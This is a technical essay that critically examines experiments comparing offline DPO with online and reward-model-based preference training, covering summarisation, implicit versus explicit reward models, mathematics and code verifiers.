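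This scaling could favour the online runs. The judged summaries are sampled at a temperature of 0.01, at which the policy almost always picks its most probable token. Online DPO trains sharpened probabilities, which are close to those used in this sampling, while offline DPO trains the ordinary ones. The paper calls the scaling standard practice and does not measure its effect.

The data differ in more than one way, because keeping only the top and bottom of 25 summaries also widens the difference in score within each pair. If the scores for a post followed a normal distribution, the extremes would be about 3.9 standard deviations apart on average, compared with 1.1 for two summaries chosen at random. A wider difference also makes the label more reliable. Under the Bradley-Terry model, raters pick the better summary 62 per cent of the time when the scores differ by 0.5, and 88 per cent of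 the time when they differ by 2. Ranking 25 summaries for every post is practical only with a reward model, so this is a real benefit of having one, but it is unrelated to searching a smaller set of policies. Training on two random samples from the 25 would show how much of the difference in performance it explains, but the paper does not report such a run.

The new pairs also come from the model the policy starts from, while the human-labelled pairs come from many other models. Tang and colleagues had found that offline training works better on answers from a policy close to the one being trained. This difference between the runs remains even if the new pairs contain no new facts about the raters.

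A more direct test of H6 would keep the 25 summaries but have the DPO policy rank them as an implicit reward model. The pairs from both rankings would then contain the policy's own answers and a strong contrast. If explicit reward models help because they are easier to learn, the pairs from their rankings should still train a better policy. Swamy and colleagues compare how well the two kinds of reward model choose among finished summaries, but they don't train policies on the implicit model's rankings.

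### Weaker regularisation

One rival explanation, from *The Importance of Online Data*, is that direct fitting cannot keep the policy close to the reference policy on answers outside the dataset. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap but give four reasons to think it isn't the whole cause. Three rely on other papers. Adding an explicit KL penalty to DPO does not fully close the gap. SimPO, a direct fitting method with no reference policy, does well on several benchmarks. Online methods also do better on some tasks where staying near the reference policy matters little.

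Their fourth reason is that their own offline and online runs use the same regulariser and still differ. This does not count against the rival explanation, which also predicts a gap when the loss is identical. The DPO loss restrains the policy only on the answers in its training pairs. In an online run, the starting policy wrote those answers, so the restraint applies to the kind of summaries the policy is likely to produce. In an offline run, other models wrote them, and the policy can drift towards summaries that appear in no pair.

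The result with the KL penalty is better evidence because the penalty directly adds the restraint that was missing. It suggests that some factor besides restraint also contributes, but not that this factor is a simpler reward.

### Easier optimisation

Xu and colleagues argued that direct fitting is a harder optimisation problem. Swamy and colleagues reply that the two routes here minimise the same loss on the same number of pairs, and that it is unclear why online pairs should make the optimisation easier. They then consider the Sudoku argument that redundant samples can reduce the computation needed to find a good policy.

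To test this, the researchers also had the policy write summaries for the posts in the supervised dataset, and used the reward model to label them. The paper says this nearly tripled the training set, although the dataset sizes it lists imply a factor of about 2.3. The win rate rose from 56.1 to 56.6 per cent with the smaller model and from 60.8 to 61.2 per cent with the larger one.

Both changes are well within sampling error, but the experiment could also have missed a true gain of two points. Its main weakness is that it adds data to runs that already had about 93,000 new pairs. The small changes suggest that further samples from the same starting policy add little at that stage. The experiment doesn't test whether the first 93,000 pairs were easier to learn from than the human-labelled pairs, which is more relevant to the gap between the routes.

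### A narrower set of preference pairs

The best public reward models learn from more varied data than developers typically use for direct fitting. Perhaps reward models can make better use of variety than policies can. The human-labelled pairs in the main experiment are also varied, so Swamy and colleagues tested this idea on a narrower dataset. The 1.4-billion-parameter supervised model wrote two summaries of each post, and GPT-4o chose the better one. The researchers trained the reward model and all the policies on these pairs. If variety caused the gap, the gap should have shrunk on this dataset.

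DPO reached a win rate of 56.8 per cent. Online DPO reached 58.8 per cent when it started from the supervised model and 65.2 per cent when it started from the DPO model. Swamy and colleagues stress the rise from 56.8 to 65.2, which is nearly as large as the rise from 49.7 to 59.3 with human labels. But the model that reached 65.2 had a second pass of policy training, and there is no two-pass DPO run for comparison.

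With equal numbers of updates, the gap is 2.0 points (56.8 against 58.8), down from 6.4 with human labels. The paper calls this unsurprising, because the online run amounts to relabelling the supervised model's summaries with a reward model instead of GPT-4o. Yet the March text says that H6 predicts the same gap across all these variations, since none of them changes how hard summaries are to write or judge. The fall of 4.4 points would therefore count against H6 if it is real, but its standard error is about 2.4 points, so it may be partly chance.

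A simpler reading is that much of the original gap came from where the training summaries came from. Offline DPO on the supervised model's own summaries did about as well as online DPO had in the main experiment (56.8 against 56.1). However, the labels had also changed: GPT-4o both labelled the new pairs and judged the results, so offline DPO was learning the judge's preferences. Human labels on the same narrow set of summaries would separate the two effects.

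The win rate of 65.2 is harder to explain by the source of the answers alone. The DPO policy wrote new summaries, and a reward model trained only on the original pairs ranked them well enough to improve the policy by 8.4 points. With human labels, a second pass of DPO added only 2.5 points. So the reward model had learned something about GPT-4o's preferences that the DPO policy was not yet using. H6 gives one possible reason. Another is that reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers, which is the one rival explanation that Swamy and colleagues say they did not falsify. They consider it incomplete, because explicit reward models also did better on held-out pairs similar to the training pairs. Razin (2026), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, disputes that the difficulty of generation is what limits implicit reward models.

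### The size of the reward model

H6 holds only if judging summaries is simpler than writing them. Swamy and colleagues tested this by pairing supervised policies of 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters with explicit reward models of different sizes. In best-of-N with up to 25 summaries per post, a reward model much smaller than the 6.9-billion-parameter policy gave nearly the same win rates as one of equal size. For the 1.4-billion-parameter policy, a much larger reward model gave no discernible improvement, whereas using a larger policy did improve the results. They conclude that approximating the reward takes a smaller network than approximating the policy.

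The flat results have other possible causes. All the reward models learned from the same roughly 93,000 pairs, and raters often disagree about summaries. If noise in the labels limits accuracy, extra parameters will not help, however complicated the raters' true preferences are. The 25 summaries also come from sampling at a temperature of 0.1, which makes them so similar that even a much better reward model could pick only a slightly better summary.

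The smallest reward model still had 1.4 billion parameters, so the experiment does not show the size at which accuracy starts to fall. It also does not directly test H6, which concerns how hard it is to learn the change that preference training should make. The policies had been fine-tuned only on human-written summaries, so the larger one's advantage reflects what it had learned about writing before any preference training. Testing H6 directly would require training policies of several sizes on the same preference pairs.

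At most, the experiment supports the premise that the reward is simple. It leaves the link from simplicity to sample complexity untested.

### Two-word summaries

If the generation-verification gap causes the advantage, removing the gap should remove the advantage. Swamy and colleagues test this by limiting summaries to two words. Writing such a short summary takes little planning, so it should be about as simple as judging one.

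No human comparisons of two-word summaries were available, so GPT-4o wrote two for each post in the preference data and picked the better one. It also wrote the reference summaries for the test posts and judged the results. The 1.4-billion-parameter supervised model had a win rate of 6.3 per cent. DPO raised this to 21.9 per cent, and online DPO, starting from the DPO model, reached 23.2 per cent.

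With 6,000 test posts, the standard error is about 0.5 points per run, so the gain of 1.3 points could be real but is small. It raised the odds of winning by 8 per cent, whereas the same step in the main experiment, from 49.7 to 59.3 per cent, raised them by 47 per cent. The difference is therefore not explained by the lower win rates here, which leave less room for change in percentage points. The 1.3 points may also include the effect of a second pass of training, which can't be separated out because there is no two-pass DPO run for this task.

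This is the result that best fits H6, since Swamy and colleagues predicted it from the length of the task. But shortening the summaries also changed several other things. In the main experiment, people labelled training pairs that came from many different models. Here GPT-4o wrote both summaries in every pair. The reward model learned to compare GPT-4o summaries, then had to rank those of a much weaker model. It may have been poor at this, which would explain the small gain whether or not judging is easier than writing. The paper does not report how accurately the reward model ranked the policy's summaries.

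The low sampling temperature may also have left the two-word policy with far fewer useful pairs than the policy in the main experiment. Suppose a summary depends on a single choice between two words, and the policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. At a temperature of 0.1, the likelier word has a probability of about 0.98, and all 25 samples are identical about 65 per cent of the time. With two such choices, they are identical about 42 per cent of the time. The top and bottom summaries are then the same, so the DPO loss has no gradient and the policy learns nothing from the pair. A longer summary with 20 such choices would almost never produce 25 identical samples.

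The result doesn't distinguish H6 from its rivals either. There are far fewer possible two-word summaries than 50-token ones, so a fixed number of pairs covers them better. According to the argument in *The Importance of Online Data*, that better coverage should also make the gap smaller.

A better test would use longer summaries of, say, five, ten and twenty words. If people or a fixed set of models wrote the pairs at every length, and the sampling temperature were high enough to give distinct candidates, a steady rise in the gap with length would be hard to attribute to a change of author. The test would still need a separate measure of coverage.

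### A reward that depends on a hidden reference

The second attempt to remove the gap makes the reward more complicated and leaves the summaries at their usual length. Swamy and colleagues score each summary with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. The score is based on the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. In the version they use, the score is twice the length of this sequence divided by the total number of words in the two texts.

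Suppose the reference is "Flatmate owes three months' rent. Should I tell the landlord?" The summary "Flatmate owes rent, should I tell someone?" shares six words with the reference, in the same order. The texts have ten and seven words, so the score is (2 × 6)/(10 + 7), or about 0.71. "My roommate hasn't paid for ages; do I inform the owner?" makes much the same point but shares only "I" and "the", so it scores about 0.19.

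The reference is the summary that a rater preferred in the original data, and neither the policy nor the reward model has access to it. An exact verifier would need a table of references, and that table would also provide the perfect summaries, so H6 predicts no advantage for the two-stage route.

The supervised model wrote 25 summaries of each post, and those with the highest and lowest ROUGE-L scores became the preferred and rejected summaries in a training pair. The 1.4-billion-parameter DPO policy scored 0.354 on the validation data. A round of online DPO with a learned reward model gave 0.352, and a second pass of offline DPO gave 0.358. The online round and the second offline pass had equal amounts of policy training, so this comparison is better controlled than the one for two-word summaries. The rise to 0.358 also shows that the DPO policy could still improve.

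But a hidden reference makes the reward hard to learn at all. A reward model can pick up general patterns, such as the usual length of a summary or the words that people tend to take from a post. It cannot predict whether a particular reference uses "flatmate" or "roommate". Any explanation in which the two-stage route needs an accurate reward model therefore predicts no gain here, even if the relative difficulty of judging and writing plays no part in it. Swamy and colleagues do not report this reward model's accuracy, so we cannot tell whether it was inaccurate or was accurate and still gave no benefit.

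The offline pairs also had advantages that only online pairs had in the main experiment. They came from the supervised model, and each pair contained the best and worst of 25 samples, ranked by the true metric. Switching to online DPO replaced these exact labels with a reward model's estimates, and the only gain was fresher samples. If the advantage in the main experiment came from the source of the answers and the contrast within pairs, direct fitting already had most of it here.

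The experiment with GPT-4o's labels is a useful comparison because its offline pairs also came from the supervised model. In that experiment, online DPO from the DPO model gained 8.4 points. The reward model could learn GPT-4o's preferences from the text of the summaries, but it could not learn the wording of a hidden reference. This suggests that the second round of training helps when the reward model can rank new summaries correctly. That is consistent with H6, but also with every other explanation that relies on a good reward model. Distinguishing between them would require a reward that a network can learn well even though it is as complicated as its optimal policy.

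### How the gap changes with the amount of data

Under H6, the two-stage route wins because it needs fewer preference pairs, so a natural test is to vary the number of pairs. Only the March 2025 text reports such a test. Swamy and colleagues ran offline DPO, and online DPO starting from the supervised model, on smaller and smaller fractions of the preference data. The gap between online and offline DPO stayed roughly constant, at 10 to 12 points.

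They reply that this does not contradict H6, which implies only that the gap vanishes with unlimited data. They infer that closing the gap on summarisation would take far more pairs than the dataset contains.

The reply is consistent, but it makes the experiment a weak test. With almost no preference pairs, neither route can learn anything about the raters, so the gap should start near zero. Under H6, the gap should then grow as the reward model learns faster than the policy, and shrink as the policy catches up. A flat stretch could lie around the peak, or it could equally be part of a gap that never closes, for example because the offline loss has a lasting weakness.

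A constant gap does not particularly suggest a difference in sample complexity. In the sparse-reward example of Shi and colleagues, both routes' errors are roughly inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, so halving the data roughly doubles the difference between them. Win rates need not track errors closely, but direct fitting's win rate should still fall more than the two-stage route's as comparisons become scarce, at least over part of the range.

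The runs with less data probably also had fewer training updates. The paper's standard settings train DPO for one pass over the pairs in batches of 128, which gives about 726 updates on the full dataset and about 73 on a tenth of it. If the runs followed those settings, offline DPO on a small fraction of the data had both fewer labels and fewer updates. Keeping the number of updates fixed would separate these effects.

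The gap of 10 to 12 points is also puzzlingly large. With the full dataset, the experiment should match the main comparison, in which online DPO from the supervised model led by 6.4 points with the smaller model and 5.9 with the larger. Neither version of the paper explains the discrepancy. The March text doesn't give the model's size, so this experiment may have used a different model, perhaps the 6.9-billion-parameter version. Or the online runs may have started from the DPO model, contrary to the caption, which would fit better with the 9.6-point lead from that starting point in the main experiment. Sampling error could account for a few points at one dataset size, but it is less likely to explain a consistent difference at all of them.

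The ICLR submission omits this experiment, but its abstract and the one published in 2026 both claim that the two-stage route requires less data than offline fine-tuning. To measure that difference in data, one would have to find how many more pairs direct fitting needs to match the win rate of an online run trained on a given number of pairs, with both routes trained until they stop improving. A constant gap in win rate does not provide this number. H6 predicts that the number of extra pairs is large for ordinary summaries and close to zero for tasks on which judging is as hard as writing.

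## The rival explanation that implicit reward models rely on surface wording

Explicit reward models usually judge answers better than implicit ones trained on the same preference pairs. H6, the hypothesis that the two-stage route searches only policies optimal for simple rewards, could explain this because an implicit model has to learn a policy, which is a more complicated function than the reward. Razin and co-authors argue instead that an implicit model learns which tokens the preferred answers contained, and that little of what it learns carries over to answers with the same meaning but different wording.

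When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they asked how its policies generalise outside the training data compared with policies trained on an explicit reward. Their first results suggested little difference. Tajwar and colleagues later argued that online training does better when the highest-scoring answers lie outside the range of the preference data. This advantage requires a reward model that is still accurate on those answers. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* numbers this explanation H5.

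### Predicting held-out choices

Replacing DPO's implicit reward model with an explicit one both removes the reference policy and replaces a sum over tokens with one score for the whole answer. To separate these changes, Swamy and colleagues also trained an implicit model without a reference policy. All three kinds of model started from the same supervised checkpoint and learned from the same pairs. The ICLR submission reports their validation likelihood, which is the probability a model gives to raters' choices on held-out pairs. Random guessing scores 0.5.

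| Reward model | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit, from DPO | 0.526 | 0.545 |
| Implicit, no reference policy | 0.567 | 0.598 |
| Explicit | 0.593 | 0.610 |

At both model sizes, removing the reference policy helps more than replacing the sum over tokens with a single score (0.041 versus 0.026 for the smaller model, and 0.053 versus 0.012 for the larger). H6 concerns only the change to a single score, so it could account for about two-fifths of the explicit model's lead over DPO at the smaller size and less than a fifth at the larger.

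Likelihood depends on how far apart the scores are as well as on their order. A model that ranks every pair correctly with scores only 0.1 apart has a likelihood of 0.525, about the same as the smaller DPO model. DPO's scores all start at zero because the policy starts as a copy of the reference policy. With β at 0.05, training has to change the odds between two answers by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million, to move their scores 1.0 apart. The model without a reference policy uses a β of 1/53, but it starts with the supervised model's log-probabilities, which already differ between answers. For example, two summaries with log-probabilities of −60 and −80 start with scores 0.38 apart. DPO's low likelihood may therefore partly reflect small gaps between scores rather than poor ranking.

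The training settings add to this doubt. The explicit model uses a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, ten times DPO's 3 × 10⁻⁷. The model without a reference policy appears to share DPO's rate, since its listed settings differ from DPO's only in β. If Swamy and colleagues chose the lower rate for its effect on the policy's win rate, it may not be the best one for an implicit reward model.

Best-of-N avoids the problem of small scores because it uses only their order. Swamy and colleagues used each reward model to pick the best of up to 25 summaries, written by supervised and DPO policies of both sizes. With enough summaries to choose from, the explicit model's picks were the best and those of DPO's implicit model were the worst, the same order as in the table. The models therefore differ in how well they rank summaries, but the difference in learning rates could contribute to that too.

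### Reward models with separate tuning

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tuned explicit reward models and DPO separately. They chose one pass at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶ for explicit models and two passes at 10⁻⁶ for DPO. With a seven-billion-parameter Gemma model, the best explicit setting ranked 81.4 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, and the best DPO setting 80.5 per cent. DPO did worst, at 78.1 per cent, with a single pass, a low learning rate and a low β, the combination closest to Swamy and colleagues' settings.

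In their main experiment, Lin and colleagues trained three language models on each of three preference datasets. They tested every reward model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on five other datasets. The average scores of the explicit and implicit reward models across the nine combinations of language model and training dataset differed by less than 0.1 points on the held-out pairs. On the other datasets, the explicit model led in all nine combinations, by between 1.0 and 4.9 points.

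The equal accuracy on familiar pairs is hard for H6 to explain. The March 2025 text of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* claims that a reward is easier to learn than a policy "even over the same function class". If so, the explicit reward model should also be more accurate on pairs like those it learned from. It might be more accurate with very little data, but the smallest of the three datasets had about 22,000 comparisons, far fewer than the 93,000 in the summarisation experiments.

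The explicit model's lead on unfamiliar data also had exceptions. A two-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on chatbot comparisons averaged 60.1 per cent on the reward-model benchmark RewardBench as an implicit reward model and 56.3 per cent as an explicit one. With the other two training datasets, the explicit version scored 5.7 and 6.9 points higher.

Lin and colleagues also had an explicit and an implicit reward model rank the same policy's answers, a comparison that the summarisation experiments lacked. They trained the smaller Gemma model with DPO, sampled eight answers to each of a new set of prompts, and kept the best and worst for another round of DPO. On AlpacaEval, the DPO policy had a length-corrected win rate of 10.1 per cent. One further round raised this to 13.6 per cent with the explicit model's rankings and to 11.0 per cent with the DPO policy's own implicit rankings. A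 second round added little in either case.

In the first round, both sets of new pairs came from the same policy and paired its best answer with its worst. Neither fresh answers nor the strong contrast within pairs can explain the difference, so the explicit reward model must have contributed to it. The experiment covers only one small model, and the paper gives no margin of error for these win rates. The result supports H5, but it is equally consistent with any other explanation of why explicit models rank new answers better.

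### How one training step changes the score of another answer

Razin and co-authors look for the cause in how the two models compute their scores. A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called its hidden representation, h. An explicit reward model multiplies the representation of the finished answer by a list of weights and adds up the results to get its score. A language model has a separate list of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and uses each list with the representation of the preceding text to compute that token's logit. To keep the math manageable, Razin and co-authors hold the representations fixed and train only these weights.

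For an explicit model, a training step on one pair changes the score of some other answer y′ to a prompt x′ by

Δr(x′, y′) = η · g · ⟨ h(x′, y′), h(x, y⁺) − h(x, y⁻) ⟩

Here η is the learning rate, g is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong choice, and the brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The new answer's score rises if its representation is more closely aligned with the preferred answer's than with the rejected answer's, and the words affect the score only through these representations.

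Suppose raters prefer the one-word answer "agree" to "disagree", and the model represents four possible answers as (1, 0) for "agree", (−1, 0) for "disagree", (0.8, 0.6) for "concur" and (−0.8, 0.6) for "dissent". The training step raises the score of "agree" by 2 and lowers that of "disagree" by 2. It also raises "concur" by 1.6 and lowers "dissent" by 1.6, although neither word was in the training pair.

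For an implicit model, the change is a sum over every combination of a token in the new answer and a token in one of the training answers. Each term multiplies the similarity of the two preceding texts by a coefficient

ρ = [1 if the tokens match, otherwise 0] − p − q + s

where p and q are the probabilities of each token in the other's place, and s measures how far the two next-token distributions overlap. Terms from the preferred answer count positively and those from the rejected answer negatively. The coefficient is positive when the tokens match. When they differ, it is often negative if each would fit well in the other's place, as synonyms do.

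Suppose the policy in the example gives "agree", "disagree", "concur" and "dissent" probabilities of 0.6, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.1. The step raises the logit of "agree" by one unit and lowers that of "disagree" by one. Because the probabilities must still sum to one, this also lowers every log-probability by 0.5 units (0.6 − 0.1). The score of "agree" therefore rises by 0.5 and that of "disagree" falls by 1.5. The scores of "concur" and "dissent" both fall by 0.5, so the implicit model has learned nothing about which of those two words raters would prefer.

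Theorem 2 of the paper generalizes this. It assumes that representations are fixed, the learning rate is small enough, and both kinds of model can rank every training pair correctly. All answers are single tokens, and no test answer appears among the training answers. Both models then learn to rank the training pairs perfectly, but the implicit model's accuracy on the test pairs stays at exactly 50 per cent, however long it trains. The explicit model eventually ranks correctly every test pair that is ranked correctly by the linear rule that separates the training pairs by the widest margin.

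In the theorem, the implicit model fails because training never changes the weights of a token that appears in no training answer. This is an extreme case, because training a real network also changes the representations that all tokens share, and most new answers consist of common words that also appear in the training answers. But the theorem concerns one-token answers, for which *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* argues that the reward and the policy are equally complex. An implicit reward model can therefore generalise worse even when writing an answer is no harder than judging it.

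### Changes of wording and changes of subject

To test the mechanism with all weights trainable, Razin and co-authors used prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four answers expressing agreement, which they labelled as preferred, and four expressing disagreement. They trained explicit and implicit reward models from four small language models. Both kinds ranked every pair correctly when the answers kept their original wording. When the answers were paraphrased, the explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2 per cent of pairs correctly.

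The implicit models preferred the wrong paraphrase almost every time, so they were not guessing. Negative coefficients between synonyms could produce this reversal. However, the experiment used the same few answers for every prompt, so a few chance features of their wording could determine the whole result.

A larger experiment used six language models of one to eight billion parameters. The researchers trained reward models either on UltraFeedback, a collection of chatbot answers that GPT-4 compared, or on RewardMATH, a collection of solutions to math problems. The table shows the percentage of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over the six models.

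| Training data | Test data | Explicit (%) | Implicit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Chat | The same chat answers, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Mathematics | A different mathematics dataset | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

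On a different mathematics dataset, the implicit models fell from near-perfect accuracy to little better than chance, while the explicit models' accuracy did not fall. This appears to support the wording account strongly, but the two datasets could also differ in other ways, such as who wrote the solutions and what kinds of mistake they contain.

The chat results are a cleaner test because only the wording or language of the answers changed. If implicit models depend more on wording, they should lose more accuracy than explicit ones. Instead, they lost 4.4 points and the explicit models lost 8.7, so the explicit models' lead shrank from 10.6 points to 6.3. According to the paper, held-out answers already differ in wording from the training answers. This could explain why explicit models lead before any rewording, but not why further rewording narrows the lead.

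When the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, the implicit models scored 9.9 points higher than the explicit ones. H5 therefore cannot be right if it means that explicit reward models generally do better on unfamiliar data. But the online policies in the summarisation experiments wrote new summaries of the same kind of post, which is much closer to a change of wording than of subject.

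The two studies also disagree. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the explicit model led by 10.6 points in Razin and co-authors' study, but by at most 2.7 for each of Lin and colleagues' three models. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, which tests mathematics and code, Lin and colleagues' explicit model trained on UltraFeedback scored 83.0 per cent and their implicit one 71.7, the opposite of the result in the table. They report this reasoning result for only one language model, but such large differences between the studies suggest that the size and even the direction of the gap depend heavily on the language model and training settings.

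Razin and co-authors also tested two other possible causes of the gap in accuracy. They trained explicit models on the representations of every partial answer as well as the finished one, and they trained implicit models without a reference policy. Neither change accounted for the gap. In Swamy and colleagues' experiment, however, removing the reference policy closed most of the gap in likelihood. The two findings are compatible if the reference policy mainly affects the size of DPO's scores.

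A third kind of reward model helps explain why implicit and explicit models generalise differently. It prompts a language model to judge whether an answer is good and uses the probability of "Yes" as the score. Razin and co-authors found that it generalises much like an explicit model, although its score, like an implicit model's, comes from token probabilities. Both it and the explicit model process the whole answer before scoring it.

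### Verifying without being able to generate

The ICLR submission uses H6 to explain the differences in validation likelihood, on the grounds that an implicit model has to learn something equivalent to a generator to fit the training pairs. Razin and co-authors argue that this is mistaken, because an implicit model can verify answers it has almost no chance of generating.

They call a reward model a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct answer at least δ higher than every incorrect one. In their Theorem 1, they take any reference policy, multiply the probability of each correct answer by exp(δ/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. This makes the implicit score of every correct answer exactly δ higher than that of every incorrect one, but it raises the total probability of a correct answer by a factor of at most exp(δ/β), however large the problem is.

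Suppose the task is to find a round trip through 20 towns, and the reference policy finds a valid one with probability 10⁻¹⁷. With δ = 1 and β = 0.05, the factor is again about 485 million. The new policy verifies trips perfectly but still finds a valid one only about once in 200 million attempts.

The experiment used the same kind of task, the search for a Hamiltonian cycle. Each prompt described a network with at least one valid round trip. Both answers listed the network's points in some order, but only the preferred answer was a valid trip. Razin and co-authors trained each kind of reward model three times from a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. Both kinds ranked all the training pairs correctly. On test pairs, the explicit models were right 98.0 per cent of the time and the implicit models 99.3 per cent. When the researchers used the implicit models to generate trips, the models produced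 no valid ones, even for the networks they had trained on.

The theorem is weaker evidence against H6 than the experiment is. It constructs the soft-optimal policy for a reward of δ for correct answers and zero for the rest. To produce that policy's probabilities one token at a time, a network would have to compute how likely the reference policy is to complete each partial trip. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* describes this difficulty with soft Q-functions. The theorem shows that such a policy can be a poor generator, but not that a network can represent it or learn it from a reasonable number of pairs.

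A network can avoid that difficulty because other policies also rank the answers correctly. For example, a policy could follow only existing roads and check the road home at the last step. It would give almost no probability to an invalid trip, even if it often reached a dead end when generating its own trips. This check suits an implicit model because it splits into one small test per token. A rater's opinion of a summary may not split as easily, so implicit models could still be at a disadvantage on summaries.

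The experiment therefore refutes the claim that an implicit model must learn to generate before it can verify, but not the claim that a good policy takes more preference pairs to learn than a good reward model. Both kinds of reward model scored close to 100 per cent, so a difference in sample complexity would be hard to see without training on much smaller sets of pairs. The main claim of H6 is about the quality of the policy, and direct fitting produced a model that could judge trips almost perfectly but could not write one, as H6 would lead us to expect.

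Razin and co-authors accept this limit. They write that generation-verification gaps may still cause differences between policies trained with DPO and with RLHF, and deny only that these gaps explain the accuracy of reward models. The experiment also doesn't show that RLHF would have done better on this task, because RLHF can't reinforce valid trips if the policy never samples one.

### Whether wording explains the summarisation results

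Razin and co-authors suggest that reliance on wording could also explain why DPO policies do worse. In the main summarisation experiment, other models wrote most of the answers that raters compared. DPO would learn to favour the wording of the preferred answers, while an explicit reward model could apply the same preferences to answers in the policy's own wording. Online DPO would then train the policy on the words it is likely to use.

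If implicit reward models rely on surface wording, the gap should shrink when the policy writes the training pairs itself. It did shrink in the experiment with GPT-4o's labels, where H6 predicted no change. However, the new labels or chance may explain part of the drop.

The wording account also predicts no gap with ROUGE-L, because generalising across paraphrases does not help when the score depends on shared words. H6 predicts the same result for a different reason, so this experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

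Its prediction for two-word summaries is less clear. Two summaries with the same meaning, such as "rent dispute" and "flatmate trouble", may share no words, which should put an implicit model at a serious disadvantage. But the training pairs cover such short summaries well, so most words in a new one would have appeared in many training answers, which should keep the disadvantage small. Measuring how many of the words in the policy's summaries appeared in the training pairs would show which effect was stronger.

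A task with one-word answers and many synonyms would better distinguish the two explanations. Writing the answer would be about as easy as judging it, so H6 predicts no advantage for the two-stage method. The surface-wording explanation predicts a large advantage if the preference pairs contained only some of the synonyms and the policy tended to use the others.

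## Evidence from reasoning, code and learning from demonstrations

H6 predicts that the two-stage route has a larger advantage on long, multi-step tasks, no advantage where judging an answer is as hard as producing one, and a smaller advantage as preference data grow. Reasoning and code seem suited to testing this because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but most of these experiments use a program to check the answers. The program gives the online run new information, so the original puzzle does not arise, though the experiments can still measure how much fresh answers help.

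### Mathematics with a checker

Lanchantin and colleagues also trained their eight-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with known answers. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and a program checked the final answers against the known ones. For DPO, they trained the model on one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, picked at random. They also tested group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a relative of PPO that samples a group of answers to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average.

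| Training | Math500 (% correct) | NuminaMath (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 33.9 |
| DPO, answers from the starting model | 53.7 | 36.4 |
| DPO, answering model updated every 100 steps | 58.9 | 39.3 |
| DPO, answering model updated every 10 steps | 57.2 | 39.4 |
| DPO, answering model updated every step | 58.7 | 39.6 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 |

The standard errors are 1.1 to 1.6 points on Math500 and about half a point on NuminaMath, so the last four rows hardly differ. Answers from a copy of the model up to 100 steps old were recent enough to train on. On ordinary user requests, a gap of 100 steps made training unstable, although 32 steps already covered the whole training set in that case.

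The second row is what Lanchantin and colleagues call offline DPO. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* would call it online DPO, because the starting policy writes all the answers in one round. The five-point gap on Math500 between offline and online DPO, by the first definition, therefore measures the value of later rounds, which the summarisation experiments did not include.

Mathematics takes more steps than most user requests, so under H6 we would expect online training to have a larger advantage there, but its advantage was smaller. Moving from offline to online DPO raised the odds of a correct answer on Math500 by 23 per cent, while it more than doubled the odds of winning on the AlpacaEval requests. The comparison is rough, because training on user requests used a reward model's scores and paired the best answer with the worst. That reward model was also a poor guide to reasoning, since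 online DPO on user requests alone lowered accuracy on Math500 from 47.4 to 35.0 per cent.

A better-known comparison is between RL and supervised fine-tuning. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained models on a navigation task and on a card game in which the player has to make 24 from four cards. They then tested the models under changed rules, such as counting the jack, queen and king as 11, 12 and 13 instead of 10. Under the new rules, the RL models did better than before training, and the supervised models did worse. The two methods learned from different information, because a checker supplied the reward for RL, while the supervised models imitated correct answers and never saw wrong ones. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) later traced much of the supervised models' failure to training prompts whose instructions never varied. Supervised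 models trained on more varied prompts handled new instructions well.

### Code verifiers of three sizes

Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026), in *Aletheia*, trained models to recognise correct programs without running them. The model receives a programming problem and two to five candidate solutions, exactly one of which passes every test. It reasons about the candidates and selects one as correct. Both DPO and GRPO used correctness labels obtained by running the programs, so neither learned a reward from preference pairs.

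For DPO, the researchers sampled 100 answers to each training prompt from models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and paired correct answers with incorrect ones. GRPO sampled 16 new answers to each prompt from the current policy. Both methods made 781 updates, but each GRPO update used 64 prompts, or 1,024 answers, while each DPO update used 64 pairs, or 128 answers.

The next table shows how often each model named the correct program, averaged over four test sets. Random guessing scores 32.1 per cent. The last two columns show accuracy among only the answers that ended in a readable verdict, calculated by dividing each overall accuracy by the share of such answers.

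| Parameters | DPO (%) | GRPO (%) | Gap (points) | DPO, readable verdicts (%) | GRPO, readable verdicts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 21.11 | 44.38 | 23.27 | 49 | 45 |
| 7 billion | 55.88 | 65.05 | 9.17 | 59 | 70 |
| 14 billion | 73.89 | 80.54 | 6.65 | 74 | 84 |

Venkatkrishna and colleagues conclude that online training matters less as models grow. However, the drop from 23.27 to 9.17 points largely reflects whether the models finished their answers. The smallest DPO model often did not stop writing, and it gave a readable verdict only 43 per cent of the time. When it did give one, it was right slightly more often than the GRPO model, though it may have finished mainly on the easier lists.

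The further drop to 6.65 points is partly due to the higher scores, which leave less room for improvement. GRPO's odds of a correct choice were 47 per cent higher than DPO's at seven billion parameters and 46 per cent higher at 14 billion. Each model was trained only once, so chance variation between runs could account for some of these differences.

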